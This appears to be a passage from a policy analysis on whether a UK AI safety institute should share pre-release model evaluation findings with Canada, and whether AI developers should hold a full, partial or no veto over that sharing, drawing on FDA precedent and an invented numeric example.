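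Pellworth's signature wouldn't bind Canada, so Canada would have to make its own confidentiality commitment, accepting the terms that cover purpose, onward sharing, destruction and breaches. Pellworth might reasonably ask to see that commitment before signing. The British government would also have to agree to share any sensitive test questions that its institute wrote.

Pellworth should get a copy of everything the UK institute sends under the letter. FDA doesn't promise this to drug companies, but its fear of alerting a company under investigation doesn't apply when the company has agreed to the transfer. The promise would put little burden on the institute and would let Pellworth check that officials had kept to the agreed level of detail. Pellworth doesn't obviously need to hold the institute harmless, since neither the British competition authority's waiver nor the Australia–Fiji letter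 includes such a promise.

Pellworth might not know who reads the findings inside the Canadian government. Under their October 2026 partnership, the UK and Canada plan to use Five Eyes intelligence channels where appropriate for sensitive reporting, according to the Cabinet Office. Those channels may be more secure than email, but they would probably make readers harder to identify. Pellworth could ask both governments to keep a list of readers, though they might refuse.

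### The argument over a developer veto

The case for letting developers block sharing rests on how little power the institutes have. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only new legislation could change this in the UK. If a developer expects a bad result to reach several governments, it can decline the test. The UK institute would then learn nothing, and the developer would lose the chance to have outside experts find a weakness before criminals do. A veto gives the developer less reason to decline. The developer also knows better than anyone which details would help a competitor.

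The best reply is that developers have their own reasons to keep cooperating. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and a developer that withdrew would lose that help. It might also have to explain its decision to customers and politicians. This reply is only partly convincing, because no one has measured how many AI developers would leave.

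An invented example shows why that number matters. Suppose the UK institute tests 20 models a year and finds serious weaknesses in four. If developers can veto sharing, they let the institute tell Canada about two of the four. Without a veto, developers withhold five models from testing, including one with a serious weakness. The institute finds the other three weak models and tells Canada about all of them, so Canada learns about one more than before while the UK learns about one fewer. But if the five withheld models included three of the four weak ones, both countries would learn about only one and be worse off than with the veto. A developer that already suspects a problem has more reason to withhold its model, so this second outcome is a serious possibility.

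The case against letting developers veto sharing is that they have the strongest motive to refuse when a result is most worrying. The institute produced the result, often with public money, and the people at risk may live in a country that had no say in the agreement. In 2000, FDA refused to give drug companies a veto, partly because dishonest companies could misuse it.

A defender of the veto can answer that a foreign government can also learn about a model directly from its developer, but that government would then depend on the developer's judgement of its own model. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks with Australia's AI institute and to take part in joint evaluations, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026). Google DeepMind's safety framework says that the company aims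 to inform appropriate governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that it has not dealt with. In both cases the developer largely decides what to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's commitments on sharing results a score of 50%, partly because the company has discretion over what it would tell governments.

A partial veto would probably work better than a full veto or none, though the medicines record can't prove this. The developer could block the sharing of prompts, transcripts and technical details, but not a short warning that its model had a serious, unrepaired weakness and was about to be released to the public. FDA's 1993 rule makes a similar distinction between unpublished test results and manufacturing secrets. Drug companies kept submitting their files under that rule, but they couldn't sell new drugs in the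 United States without doing so. An institute that relies on voluntary access would have to agree on the exception with developers before testing their models, and some might refuse.
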